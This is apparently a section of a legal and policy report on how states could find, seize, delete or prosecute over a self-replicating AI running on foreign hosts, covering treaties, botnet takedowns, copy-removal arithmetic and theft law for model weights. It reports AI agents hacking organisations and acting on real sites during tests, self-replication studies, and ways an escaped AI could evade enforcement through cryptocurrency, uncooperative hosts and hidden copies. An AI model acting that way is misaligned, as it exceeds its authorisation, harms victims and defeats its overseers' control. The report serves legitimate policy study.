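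The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* called the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations in November. *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Australia will create an AI safety regulator and make AI companies report hacks.

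The other companies made similar disclosures. ABC News reports that Anthropic's models hacked into three organisations during testing, and that Meta blamed a "misconfiguration" for a test in which its model reached the internet and hacked another company. Google had made a comparable disclosure by late September. In October Anthropic reported further unintended actions on real websites, some of them American government sites. In one case, in July, a Claude model sent a false tip about unsolved murders to the Philadelphia police, who called the two months Anthropic took to detect and report it "unacceptable".

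### Jurisdiction when a company stands behind the AI

Stan (2026), in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, writes that nobody can yet answer that question. The uncertainty is about fault, and it would exist even if everything had happened inside one country. Australia's right to make law for the Medicare incident is fairly clear, because the portal was Australian and the intrusion took effect there. Australia's Criminal Code covers unauthorised access to data if the result occurs in Australia, even if the person responsible acted abroad. But the offence requires someone who intended the access and knew it was unauthorised, and OpenAI has called the incident unintentional.

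Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security executive quoted by ABC News, compares the companies to a tiger's owner who leaves the cage unlocked. The owner did not intend what the tiger did but knew it could happen. Civil negligence claims work in roughly this way, without requiring intent, and criminal law can be written to do the same. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that the Australian review asks for options for a "failure to prevent" offence. Australia already has such an offence for foreign bribery. A company is guilty if someone working for it pays a bribe, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent this. A similar offence for AI would let prosecutors focus on the company's precautions rather than anyone's intent.

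American courts do not normally collect another country's criminal fines, so Australia would still have to rely on OpenAI's assets and business in Australia to enforce one. The review seems to take this into account, since it recommends that the government keep encouraging AI companies to set up research and safety work in the country, "to maximise leverage".

The timeline also shows that Australia could not have used any of its powers for nearly three months, because it did not know that anything had happened. No rule of jurisdiction can fix this problem. Australia found out because OpenAI searched its own records and sent an email, and an AI with no operator has nobody to do that.

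### Who can still receive an order in the worked case

The developer in California is the easiest party to find, but it is among the least able to help because it cannot stop copies running on other people's machines. An American court can order it to preserve evidence and explain how the model works, and the bank might sue it for guarding the weights badly. Nelson's tiger comparison is harder to apply once someone has stolen the weights. Whoever copied them is a more natural defendant, if anyone can identify that person and the state where they live is willing to act.

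The three hosts are more useful. A host that knows nothing about its customer's conduct has probably committed no crime, and under the European Union's Digital Services Act it is generally not liable for illegal material it stores for a customer until it learns of the material. Once an Irish court tells the Irish host what it is running, the host can no longer plead ignorance. It can switch off the machine and hand over its records of payments and connections, which may lead to the other copies. The same has to happen in Singapore and Brazil, under their own laws and preferably on the same day, because a surviving copy can pay for a replacement.

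If all three hosts were subsidiaries of one American cloud company, an American court might achieve this with a single order to the parent. Richardson and colleagues' hooks would matter most in this case. If the hosts were small local firms, each state would have to act on its own.

Canada cannot send police to any of the hosts, but a Canadian court could order companies with business in Canada to stop serving the AI, such as a cryptocurrency exchange or the issuer of a digital dollar in the AI's wallet. *Google v. Equustek* (2017) is a helpful precedent. A company accused of selling copied products had left British Columbia and was trading online from an unknown location. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld an order that Google, which had done nothing wrong, remove the company's websites from its search results worldwide. An order against companies serving the AI might not work everywhere.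 Google persuaded a federal judge in California that the *Equustek* order was unenforceable in the United States, though the Canadian court then refused to lift it. Canada could also forbid its own residents to buy the AI's services, which would cut the AI's income if many of its customers were Canadian.

Each of these orders works only if the person or company receiving it depends on the state that issues it. The AI could reduce its exposure by holding bitcoin, selling to customers in many countries and renting from hosts that accept cryptocurrency and don't check who their customers are. It would then pay more for worse machines, which matters if it has to cover its own costs, but it might survive. A host in a country that declines to cooperate can ignore a Canadian order. If a copy is running on a hijacked computer whose owner doesn't know about it, the authorities have nobody to order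 until they find the machine.

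## How states seize or shut down software that runs abroad

When a state has nobody to order, or nobody who will obey, it can act on the software itself. Police who seize a car simply take it away from the driver, but seizing a program can mean several different acts. The Budapest Convention of 2001, the main treaty on cybercrime, requires its parties to let their authorities seize a machine or disk that holds computer data on their own territory, make and keep a copy of the data, preserve it unaltered, and remove it or make it inaccessible.

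Only some ways of seizing or deleting software would stop an AI. If Irish police copy the weights from the host's disk, they have evidence and a usable model, but the AI keeps running. In the Google case, Judge Rueter did not count copying as a seizure. If the police take the machine, the copy on it stops, even if nobody can read the data sealed inside the chip. Deleting the files also works, provided the police find the backups.

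Police can also target the domain name and money that a program depends on. Customers find an online service through its domain name, such as example.com, and a court can order the company that manages the name to redirect it to a police notice. The program keeps running, though, and can advertise a new address. Police can freeze the program's money if an exchange or the issuer of a digital currency cooperates. Witts (2026) reports in *Europol, Microsoft, And Industry Partners Recover 27 Million Stolen Credentials* that one operation in June froze more than €41 million of criminals' cryptocurrency.

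Taking the secret key would give the state control of the wallet. Without the key, a court order may have little effect. In 2020 the Irish authorities confiscated 6,000 bitcoin, then worth over €50 million, from a cannabis grower called Clifton Collins. He had hidden the keys in a fishing-rod case, which apparently went to the dump, and for years the state could not move the coins. The AI in the worked case keeps its key where nobody can copy it, so Ireland could again have a court order over coins it cannot move.

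### Court cases against things

A court normally hears from the owner of a thing before taking or selling it. An action in rem (Latin for "against a thing") lets the court proceed when the owner is absent or unknown, as long as the thing is within the court's jurisdiction. Suppose a supplier has not been paid for a ship's fuel and cannot find out who owns the ship. When the ship calls at a port, the supplier can have the court there arrest it. If nobody pays, the court sells the ship and divides the money among the creditors.

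Alexander and colleagues explain that the result binds everyone with an interest in the thing, not only those who took part in the case. The buyer of the ship therefore need not fear a later claim from an unknown owner. The American government has also brought such actions against goods, including one in 1941 against packages of "Mrs. Moffat's Shoo-Fly Powders for Drunkenness".

A domain name's location is less obvious than a ship's, because the name is only an entry in a register that computers everywhere consult. Under the US Anticybersquatting Consumer Protection Act of 1999, a trademark owner can sue the domain name itself if the person who registered it cannot be found or is beyond the reach of American courts. The Act treats the name as located where the registrar or registry that assigned it is. In such a case, the court can cancel the name or transfer it to the trademark owner, but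 cannot award damages.

Harrods, the London department store, used the Act against 60 domain names that a separate company in Buenos Aires had registered through a firm in Virginia. Although both companies were foreign, a federal appeals court held in 2002 that the trial court in Virginia had jurisdiction over the names, and it upheld the transfer of 54 of them to the London store.

Congress could pass a similar law for AI, treating a model as located wherever someone stores a copy of its weights. But the domain-name statute works because a company in Virginia controls the register of domain names and obeys the courts there, and no company keeps a register of an AI's copies. If Canada passed a law placing the AI in Ottawa, a Canadian court could rule against it, but the copies in Ireland, Singapore and Brazil would keep running.

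American prosecutors face the same limit with cryptocurrency, so they try to take custody of it before they file a case. In October 2025 they filed a civil case against about 127,000 bitcoin, then worth about $15 billion, which they linked to a fraud network in Cambodia. The government already held the coins when it filed.

Many other countries confine the action in rem mostly to ships and use confiscation laws for other property. Ireland's Criminal Assets Bureau, which confiscated the Collins bitcoin, can ask a court for property that comes from crime even if nobody has been convicted. Neither kind of proceeding would require the AI to be a legal person, but the court would still need a key or physical control of a machine to enforce its judgment.

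### Asking the other state for help

A state that wants control of something abroad normally asks the country where it is located. Canadian police seeking help from Ireland, for example, would send a mutual legal assistance request through Canada's justice department to its Irish counterpart, which would pass it to the Irish police or courts. Each country checks that the request complies with its own law, and for a search or seizure it usually matters whether the conduct is a crime in both. In 2013 a review group appointed by President Obama found that the United States took about ten months on average to answer such requests.

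A request must also be part of a criminal investigation. In the worked case, no human directed the AI when it caused the bank's loss, and an AI cannot commit a crime under current law. So Canada would probably have to investigate whoever copied the weights and ran the copies, even if it didn't know who that was.

The Budapest Convention speeds some of this up. Its parties keep contact points open around the clock and can ask one another to preserve data before it disappears. CADE's *Papua New Guinea joins Budapest Convention on cybercrime* (2026) puts the number of parties at 82.

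Article 32 of the convention lets police access data in two ways without the other state's permission. They may read anything that is publicly available online, wherever it is stored. They may also obtain private data stored in another party's territory if someone with lawful authority to disclose it consents voluntarily. For example, a suspect in Toronto might log in to his Brazilian email account for the police. The AI has no operator to give this consent, and the committee that oversees the convention doubts that a hosting company can usually give it for a customer's data. Article 32 also covers only access to data, so it does not authorize police to delete anything.

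A second protocol to the convention, opened for signature in 2022, covers evidence that may be in "foreign, multiple, shifting or unknown jurisdictions", according to the Council of Europe's *Second Additional Protocol to the Cybercrime Convention*. It would let investigators ask a foreign hosting company directly who its customer is, and a foreign registrar who registered a domain name. It also provides for joint investigation teams and faster help in emergencies. Fifty-two states have signed it, but only four have ratified it, and it needs five to take effect. Two of the four, Hungary and Costa Rica, require notice whenever a foreign order for customer details reaches a provider on their territory, according to Verdragenbank's *Second Additional Protocol to the Convention on Cybercrime*.

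The United Nations has a newer and potentially wider treaty, the Convention against Cybercrime, which opened for signature in Hanoi on 25 October 2025. It covers mutual assistance, electronic evidence and the confiscation of criminal proceeds. Article 5 protects sovereignty by stating that nothing in the convention entitles a state to exercise jurisdiction on another's territory. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, counts 96 signatories in early December 2026 but only three of the 40 ratifications needed. The three are Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam, and Vietnam has declared that it will carry out the convention based on separate agreements and reciprocity, according to Verdragenbank's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*. Russia, which proposed the treaty, planned to submit it to parliament by the end of 2026, with reservations, according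 to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’*. The members have not agreed on rules for their meetings, which Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, attribute to a dispute over the role of civil society groups.

For the five states in the worked case, the position is patchy:

| State | Budapest Convention | Its second protocol | UN convention |
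|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Party | Signed, not ratified | Signed, not ratified |
| United States | Party | Signed, not ratified | Not signed |
| Brazil | Party | Not signed | Signed, not ratified |
| Ireland | Signed, not ratified by May 2026 | Not signed | Signed, not ratified |
| Singapore | Not a party | Not signed | Not signed by spring 2026 |

Canada can therefore use the Budapest Convention with Brazil, but probably not with Ireland or Singapore. It can still send those two ordinary requests, and both may well help. But Canada needs all three countries to act at about the same time, and no cybercrime treaty in force obliges them to.

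### Searching a computer without asking

Police sometimes enter a foreign computer remotely without asking the other country for help. In 2000 the FBI invited two Russian hackers to Seattle for a fake job interview and recorded their passwords as they typed. Agents then logged in to the men's servers in Chelyabinsk and downloaded the contents. An American judge allowed the evidence, partly because the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches did not cover a Russian's computers in Russia. Russia's security service opened a criminal case against one of the agents for hacking.

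The FBI knew that those servers were in Russia, but investigators often do not know where a computer is because its user hides the location. In 2015 the FBI took over Playpen, a hidden website for images of child abuse, and kept it running for about two weeks. During that time it sent visitors' computers a small program that reported their real internet addresses. The FBI searched more than 8,000 computers in 120 countries under a single warrant from a magistrate judge in Virginia.

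Several American courts later ruled that the judge had no power to authorise searches outside her own district. Since December 2016, Rule 41(b)(6) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure has let judges issue warrants for remote access outside their districts in two situations. The first is when someone has used technology to conceal where the computer or data is. The second is when hacked computers are in five or more federal court districts, so that the FBI needs only one warrant instead of one for each district. The Justice Department said that the rule was not meant to authorise searches in foreign countries, but a judge cannot know whether a computer is abroad if its location is concealed.

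The legal scholar Ahmed Ghappour argued in "Searching Places Unknown" (2017) that most such searches would reach computers abroad and extend American law enforcement into other states' territory on a scale nobody had approved. Orin Kerr and Sean Murphy replied that the danger was exaggerated, because states had not generally treated these searches as breaches of international law and foreign police had used the FBI's Playpen results to make hundreds of arrests.

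A state that cannot locate a computer does not know which country to ask for permission to access it. If it still needed permission, anyone who hid a computer well enough would be safe from every police force. This is a good reason to let investigators find out where the computer is, but a weaker reason to let them continue once they know. Dutch law draws the line roughly there. Police may enter a computer whose location they cannot establish, but are expected to ask for assistance when they learn that it is in another country. A government that wants a wider power has to accept that China or Russia will claim the same power over computers in that government's territory.

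Deleting an AI is more intrusive than reading its files. On the French and African view described earlier, any unauthorised access already breaches sovereignty, in line with the strict half of the *Lotus* judgment. Most Western states look for damage or loss of function, and it is unclear whether deleting an AI from a rented server meets that test, because the server still works and only the program has stopped. The state where the server is located is unlikely to complain about the removal of malware, which leaves the machine's owner better off. It has a better reason to protest if the program belonged to a paying customer, because the host has lost business.

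In the worked case, a state could not at first argue that it doesn't know where the AI is running, because the three locations are known. It might be able to argue this later if the AI copied itself to a machine that nobody could locate.

### What came back after police took down botnets

No state has yet had to shut down an AI that was spreading by itself. States' closest experience is with botnets, networks of hijacked computers that criminals control through their servers.

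In January 2021, police from eight countries, including Germany, the Netherlands, Ukraine and the United States, took over the servers that controlled Emotet, a botnet that had infected about 1.6 million computers in the preceding ten months. German police then used the botnet's own update system to send the infected machines a file that cut them off from the criminals and, in April, removed the malware. German police code therefore ran on private computers in many other countries, apparently without public protest from their governments. New versions of Emotet began to spread that November. Ukrainian police had arrested two people, but others who knew how to run the botnet were still free.

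The clean-up of PlugX, malware that American prosecutors attribute to hackers working for the Chinese government, shows how the need for each country's consent can slow such work. PlugX spread on USB sticks and kept contacting an internet address that its makers had abandoned. In 2023 the French security company Sekoia acquired that address for seven dollars, and infected computers in about 170 countries began contacting it. Sekoia found that it could tell the malware to delete itself, but running code on strangers' computers might be illegal, so it left the decision to each country. Only about ten had gone ahead by the end of 2024. The FBI obtained a series of warrants and, with French help, removed PlugX from about 4,250 computers in the United States, finishing in January 2025. Nobody could remotely clean infected USB sticks that were unplugged, and these can reinfect a cleaned computer.

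Since 2024, police have run Operation Endgame, a campaign against the malware that ransomware gangs use to get into computers. Its first phase took down more than 100 servers and over 2,000 domains and led to four arrests (Fortune, 2024). A year later, police had to go after new variants and successor groups (SecuringIndustry, *Operation ENDGAME cracks down on ransomware*). That phase took down more than 300 further servers and produced 20 arrest warrants (Eurojust, *Coordinated action to take down the most dangerous malware variants*, 2025). One of its targets, DanaBot, was active again by November 2025 (TechRadar, *Operation Endgame 3.0 push takes down more cybercrime servers, disrupting criminal gangs*).

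The same thing happened faster in 2026. In June, eight countries, listed in Eurojust's *Operation Endgame continues* (2026), took down 326 servers and 142 domains, some of them belonging to StealC, a program that steals passwords. Dutch police then watched for new StealC servers. By 12 November, 102 of these had been taken down, 80 of them by the Dutch, according to Politie's *Internationale actie maakt netwerken van cybercriminelen onschadelijk* (2026). That day, Europol announced the latest phase, in which nine countries seized 235 servers and 257 domains and cleaned 681 infected websites. The countries listed in Otto's *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials* (2026) include Canada and Moldova but not Russia or China.

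A few willing states can do a lot of damage to a criminal network, even one whose victims are all over the world. Eurojust's *Servers used for cybercrime around the world taken down* (2026) describes action by eight countries against a service that offered criminals internet connections in 102 countries. But police were mostly attacking a central target, such as a website, a payment system or control servers. An infected computer is fairly harmless if it gets no instructions, but a copy of an AI with its own weights doesn't need any, so police would have to deal with every copy separately. Criminals rebuilt botnets after police disrupted them, whereas an AI that can copy itself could rebuild its network without the criminals' help.

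### Whether an AI can already spread unaided

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), from the American group Palisade Research, reports that in a test, a model copied itself across four machines on three continents without human help after the initial instruction. According to The Decoder, the success rate of leading models in such tests rose from 6 to 81 per cent within a year.

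The researchers had deliberately made the target machines vulnerable and told the model to copy itself. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compared the test environments to "soft jelly" and expected much less success on a company network with even moderate monitoring. Other experts worry more about criminals who use AI agents to automate familiar attacks, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, and in those cases there would be someone to prosecute.

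A model's size also matters, because small models do not need a hosting company. Zhou and Freeman (2026), researchers at Anthropic, estimate in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small models may be only months from being able to spread across cheap household devices such as television boxes. They expect such an AI to spread slowly, doubling its numbers over a period of days, but to be hard to stop because it would have no central point to shut off. In their tests, small models managed many of the separate steps but made mistakes when combining them, while stronger models completed the whole process. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) points out that the tests were simplified and left out some security steps.

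Nobody has shown an AI continuing to spread between computers for weeks while finding its own computing power and facing defenders who try to remove it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviewed two 2025 studies with conflicting results and found that neither demonstrated this. The 2026 tests are stronger evidence, but they did not test whether an AI could outlast a determined opponent either. Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, finds the threat less new than it seems. Ordinary computer worms have spread without human help since at least 1988, although they cannot work out how to use an unfamiliar machine.

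### The arithmetic of copies

If police remove each copy with probability p, and removing one doesn't affect the chance of removing another, the probability of removing all n copies is pⁿ. With p = 0.9, this is about 0.73 for the three copies in the worked case and 0.12 for 20 copies, so at least one of the 20 would probably survive. The last column of the table shows the probability of removing every copy when one is in a state that rarely helps, where the chance of removal is 0.1.

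| Copies | Chance of removing all, if p = 0.9 | Chance of removing all, if p = 0.99 | Chance of removing all, if p = 0.9 but 0.1 for one copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.08 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.82 | 0.01 |

If that state refuses altogether, the chance is zero, however well the others do.

This calculation treats the removal as a single sweep. If the AI keeps copying itself, the calculation must also account for change over time. Suppose each copy makes new ones at a rate of r per day, and authorities remove each copy at a rate of d per day. Starting from N copies, the expected number after t days is N × e^((r−d)t), where e is about 2.718. This number grows if r is larger than d and shrinks if r is smaller.

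Suppose the copies would double every five days if left alone. This fits Zhou and Freeman's "days" and makes r about 0.14. If authorities need ten days on average to remove a copy, d is 0.1, and 20 copies become about 650 in three months. If they need only five days, d is 0.2, and the expected number after three months is well below one, so probably no copies would remain. A legal assistance request that takes ten months would be far too slow on these assumptions.

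The formula gives an average, and chance strongly affects the outcome when there are few copies. In the simplest version of the model, if r is larger than d, the probability that every copy eventually disappears is d/r raised to the power of the number of starting copies. With d at 0.1 and r at 0.14, that is about 38 per cent for three copies and less than 1 per cent for 20. This is a strong argument for acting while there are still only a few copies.

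A single uncooperative state also changes this result. Suppose it has room for 50 copies, nobody removes them, and each sends one new copy abroad every ten days. The other states then receive five new copies a day. Even if they remove copies within five days on average, faster than the copies reproduce, the number on their territory settles at about 80. They can keep the AI rare but can't eliminate it. Their best remaining option may be to reduce the number of copies in the uncooperative state by cutting off the money and chips that reach it.

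These figures depend on assumptions that are certainly wrong in detail. The removals would not be independent. If one company owned all three hosts, a single order might remove every copy or none, and the chance of removing them all would be 0.9 whether there were three or 20. A flaw that let police find one copy might also reveal the rest. But the AI might notice the first removal and copy itself faster, or move to hosts that check their customers less, which would lower the chance of removing every copy.

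The rates would not stay constant either. Doubling every five days for ten months would produce more than a billion billion copies, far more than there are computers to run them. Growth would slow long before that, as machines became scarce and each extra copy earned less. For a self-funding AI, r also depends on income, because copies that cannot pay their hosts stop running even if police do nothing. But d would probably fall too, because police would find the poorly hidden copies first, leaving the ones that are harder to find.

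The model also counts only running copies. Whoever took the weights from the Californian company may still have the file on a disk at home. A stored copy makes no money and no network connections, so police are unlikely to notice it, and that person could start the AI again after every running copy was gone.

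## When taking or copying an AI is theft, and under whose law

Copying the Californian company's weights may not be theft in the ordinary sense, however much it costs the company, because theft traditionally means taking a thing and depriving its owner of it. The copier left the company's own file in place, so the company can still run its model and sell access to it. Carrying off a disk with the weights on it would have been theft of the disk.

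### An exam paper in Liverpool

English judges dealt with this problem in *Oxford v Moss* (decided 1978, reported 1979). Paul Moss, an engineering student at Liverpool University, got an exam paper in advance, read it and put it back. Under the Theft Act 1968, a thief must intend to deprive the owner of property permanently. Moss had never meant to keep the paper, so the prosecution accused him of stealing the information on it. The judges held that information is not property under the Act. *Exam. 'preview' not criminal* (1978), on Papers Past, reports that one judge said a layman would call what Moss did cheating, but it was not a crime.

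The decision still stands. Macfarlanes' *Stop! Thief..?* suggests that someone who downloads a company's files or emails them to himself might be stealing the copies. This is hard to reconcile with the need to deprive the owner, who still has the originals. English prosecutors tend to look for another charge. Farrer & Co's *Information Matters* describes an employee who took trade secrets and admitted fraud by abuse of his position. Canada's Supreme Court also held in 1988 that nobody can steal confidential information as such, and Canada did not make it a separate crime to obtain a trade secret by fraud until 2020.

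### Goldman Sachs's trading code

Sergey Aleynikov wrote software for the high-speed trading system at the bank Goldman Sachs. On his last day, in June 2009, he uploaded more than 500,000 lines of the system's code to a server in Germany. He was leaving for a start-up that would pay him over a million dollars a year. A federal jury convicted him of two crimes, and the judge sentenced him to 97 months in prison.

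In *United States v. Aleynikov* (2012), the Second Circuit threw out both convictions. The first was under the National Stolen Property Act, which forbids moving stolen "goods" across state or national borders. The court held that the code was not a physical thing when Aleynikov took it, and that Goldman never lost the use of it. He later carried parts of it to Chicago on a laptop, but storing it on a physical object did not turn it into stolen goods.

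The second conviction was for trade secret theft. The statute then covered only secrets related to a product "produced for or placed in" commerce, and Goldman never meant to sell its system to anyone. Judge Calabresi reluctantly agreed that the statute didn't apply and hoped that Congress would fix the wording. That December, Congress's *Theft of Trade Secrets Clarification Act of 2012* (2012) extended the crime to secrets behind products and services that a business uses, or means to use, in its trade. According to Orrick's *President Obama Signs into Law the Theft of Trade Secrets Clarification Act* (2013), the bill's sponsor said that this would include code like Goldman's. The amendment also matters for AI companies because they use some models only internally.

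New York then prosecuted Aleynikov under a 1967 state law. Its drafters had in mind a group of men who took a drug company's documents, photocopied them and returned the originals. The law therefore punishes anyone who makes a "tangible reproduction" of secret scientific material with intent to appropriate its use. The New York Court of Appeals upheld his conviction in *People v. Aleynikov* (2018). It reasoned that the copy was tangible because it took up physical space on the German server's hard drive, even if the code itself was intangible. The court also found it irrelevant that Goldman kept its code, because a person can appropriate the use of something without depriving the owner of it.

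The two courts reached opposite results on the same upload mainly because the statutes differed. Like the code, a file of weights would probably be hard to fit into a law about stolen goods but easy to fit into one about copying.

### Trade secret theft

The trade secret statute in the U.S. Code is the best fit for weights. It covers all kinds of technical information, including programs and codes, however they are stored. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and it must be valuable because others do not know it. A closed model's weights qualify if the company guards them properly. Selling access to the model does not reveal the weights, since customers see only its answers. Weights that a developer has published for anyone to download are not secret.

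A leak can end the protection, because once enough strangers have a file, a later downloader can argue that it is no longer a secret. In March 2023, for example, someone posted a link on the message board 4chan to download the weights of Meta's LLaMA model, which Meta had been giving only to approved researchers. In the worked case, as far as anyone knows, nobody has published the weights.

To convict someone of the basic offence, prosecutors must show that the person knowingly took, copied or received the secret without permission. They must also show that the person intended it to benefit someone other than the owner economically, and intended or knew that this would injure the owner. The maximum sentence is ten years. Economic espionage, a more serious offence, carries up to 15 years. It applies when the intended beneficiary is a foreign power, according to the Congressional Research Service's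 *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024).

The owner can also sue. In extraordinary circumstances, a judge may order officers to seize property without warning to stop a secret from spreading. According to the statute as published by WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, the owner would have to show that a particular person probably misappropriated the secret and actually has it, and say where it is as precisely as the circumstances allow. Such an order would be of little use against an anonymous copier and three foreign hosts.

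Section 1837, in the U.S. Code (1996), extends the statute to conduct abroad if the offender is an American citizen, permanent resident or company, or if anyone committed "an act in furtherance of the offense" in the United States. The Justice Department's *Extraterritoriality*, an archived guide for prosecutors, describes these conditions as ensuring some link to the United States.

*Motorola Solutions v. Hytera Communications* (2024) shows that a slight connection to the United States can be enough for American trade secret law to reach foreign sales. Hytera, a Chinese maker of two-way radios, took Motorola's designs and code and sold radios based on them around the world. It downloaded the material in Malaysia, as Ritti (2025) reports in *In blow to Hytera, US Supreme Court won't review DTSA extraterritoriality*. The Seventh Circuit still let Motorola recover damages for foreign sales,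 because Hytera had promoted the radios at American trade shows. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *Seventh Circuit Explores Copyright and Trade Secret Extraterritoriality* notes that Motorola did not have to prove that the trade shows caused those sales. The blog's *More Thoughts on the Seventh Circuit's Motorola Decision* criticises this because other kinds of intellectual property require a closer connection. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in February 2025, which left an award of $407.4 million in place.

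American prosecutors also charged Hytera and seven of its employees. The company received a $50 million fine, but in March 2026 the Justice Department (2026) listed only one of the seven as having pleaded guilty. Courts had issued arrest warrants for the other six.

### Unauthorised access to computers

Hacking laws apply whether or not information is property, because they punish how someone gained access to it. Under section 1 of Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, prosecutors must prove that the defendant made a computer do something to get access to a program or data, that the access was unauthorised, and that he knew it was. The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and obtains information from it. A file of weights is data, so an outsider who breaks in and copies it commits an offence under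 either law.

An insider is harder to convict of hacking in the United States. Prosecutors charged Aleynikov under this Act too, but the trial judge dismissed the charge because Goldman had given him access to the code. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), holding that a police officer who looked up a number plate for a bribe had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database. So if the copier in the worked case was an engineer with permission to open the weights, a hacking charge would probably fail, but a trade secret charge could still succeed.

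The American Act covers computers abroad if their use affects American commerce or communications, and the British one applies if either the hacker or the target computer is in Britain. Hacking is also a crime in most countries, partly because the Budapest Convention requires its parties to make it one. A country may, however, leave trade-secret theft to private lawsuits. A hacking charge is therefore safer than a trade-secret charge when one state asks another for help or extradition and the conduct must be a crime in both.

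### Copyright infringement

Copyright law regulates copying, but it is uncertain whether it protects weights. American copyright law protects original works by human authors. That covers the training program, which engineers write, but an automatic process sets the billions of numbers in the weights. A developer could argue that its staff shaped those numbers through their choice of data and methods. After the LLaMA leak, Meta sent the code-sharing site GitHub a copyright notice over a program that downloaded the weights. GitHub removed the program, but no court ruled on whether the weights were protected.

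Even if copyright protects them, copying them is not always a crime. American prosecutors must prove that the infringement was wilful and, usually, that it was for commercial gain or involved copies worth more than $1,000.

Copyright also has the shortest reach of these laws. Motorola lost this part of its case because it kept identical copies of its code on servers in several countries and could not prove that Hytera had downloaded from the server in Illinois. AI companies also store weights in many data centres, so if the copier took them from one in Finland, a claim under American copyright law might fail for the same reason.

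The developer could sue under the law of each country where a copy runs. Irish law might be the most promising because it expressly protects computer-generated works that have no human author, and treats the person who made the arrangements necessary to create the work as its author.

### The case of Linwei Ding

The best-known American prosecution over AI secrets involved technical documents, not model weights. Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer at Google, uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential documents to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. They described Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of chips into a supercomputer. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, during this time he was in talks to join one Chinese technology company and then was founding another, and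 he told investors he could build such a supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria, who had also decided the Lido case, threw out the espionage convictions and upheld the rest (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Ding had applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai, but Chhabria found no sign that he meant to hand secrets to officials. The judge said the evidence suggested only an intent "to make money off the Chinese government" (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026).

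On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, as Miller (2026) reports in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Ding is appealing.

Ding was before the US courts, but the businesses he had dealt with in China were not. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him, according to Hess (2026) in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* describes them as his business network.

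### Training on another company's model

A company can also copy much of what a model can do without access to its weights. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. In September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and three other Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) says the companies hid behind intermediaries to get around geographic restrictions and broke the American developers' terms of use. China's commerce ministry replied that the accusations had no legal basis and that developers everywhere, including American ones, use the technique, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026).

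The agencies call distillation a legitimate technique in AI research. They object to how the companies got access and how much they took. Breaking the terms of use is a breach of contract, for which the developer can sue, but it isn't theft. Copyright gives the developer little protection, because a model's answers may have no human author. After *Van Buren*, a paying customer who uses the answers for a forbidden purpose has probably not committed computer fraud. A customer who keeps getting back in after the developer has blocked him has a weaker defense.

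Whether copying a model's behavior by querying it misappropriates a trade secret is a closer question. Under 18 U.S.C. § 1839, someone can misappropriate a secret by acquiring it through "improper means". Reverse engineering is not an improper means, and working out how a model behaves from its answers looks like reverse engineering. But misrepresentation is, and a company that opens thousands of accounts under false names to query the model is misrepresenting who it is.

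A 2020 Eleventh Circuit ruling, *Compulife Software v. Newman*, helps the American side. A hacker working for a competitor had used a program to collect millions of insurance quotes from a public website. The court held that this could be misappropriation of the underlying database, even though anyone could look up a single quote. An AI developer could similarly argue that a model's whole pattern of behaviour is not public even though each answer is. The argument is stronger for any hidden reasoning that the companies extracted.

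Economic espionage looks harder to prove. The agencies wrote that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, but after Ding's acquittal, prosecutors would need evidence that the companies intended to benefit that government or knew they would.

If someone had built the AI in the worked case by distilling the Californian model, no file would have been stolen, and the developer might have only a contract claim against a customer who had given a false name.

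### Thief and victim when one of them is an AI

So far the person who takes something and the person who loses it have both been people or companies. An AI that is not a legal person cannot legally commit theft or be a victim of it. The American trade secret statute begins with "Whoever", which American law defines to include companies and individuals but not things. Theft also requires a guilty state of mind, which courts look for in persons, and property that belongs to somebody else. Nobody can steal from an AI that the law treats as a thing, because a thing cannot own property.

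When an AI takes something, it is theft only if a person sent the AI to take it, and that person is the thief. The same reasoning applies to animals and young children. If a dog takes a butcher's sausages, nobody has committed theft unless a person sent the dog. If a man sends a five-year-old into a shop to take a watch, he is the thief, because the law treats the child as his instrument.

| What happens | Who could be the offender | Who is the victim | Who could prosecute in the worked case |
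|---|---|---|---|
| A person takes the AI | Whoever copied the weights, or knowingly received them | The developer | United States; perhaps the copier's home state |
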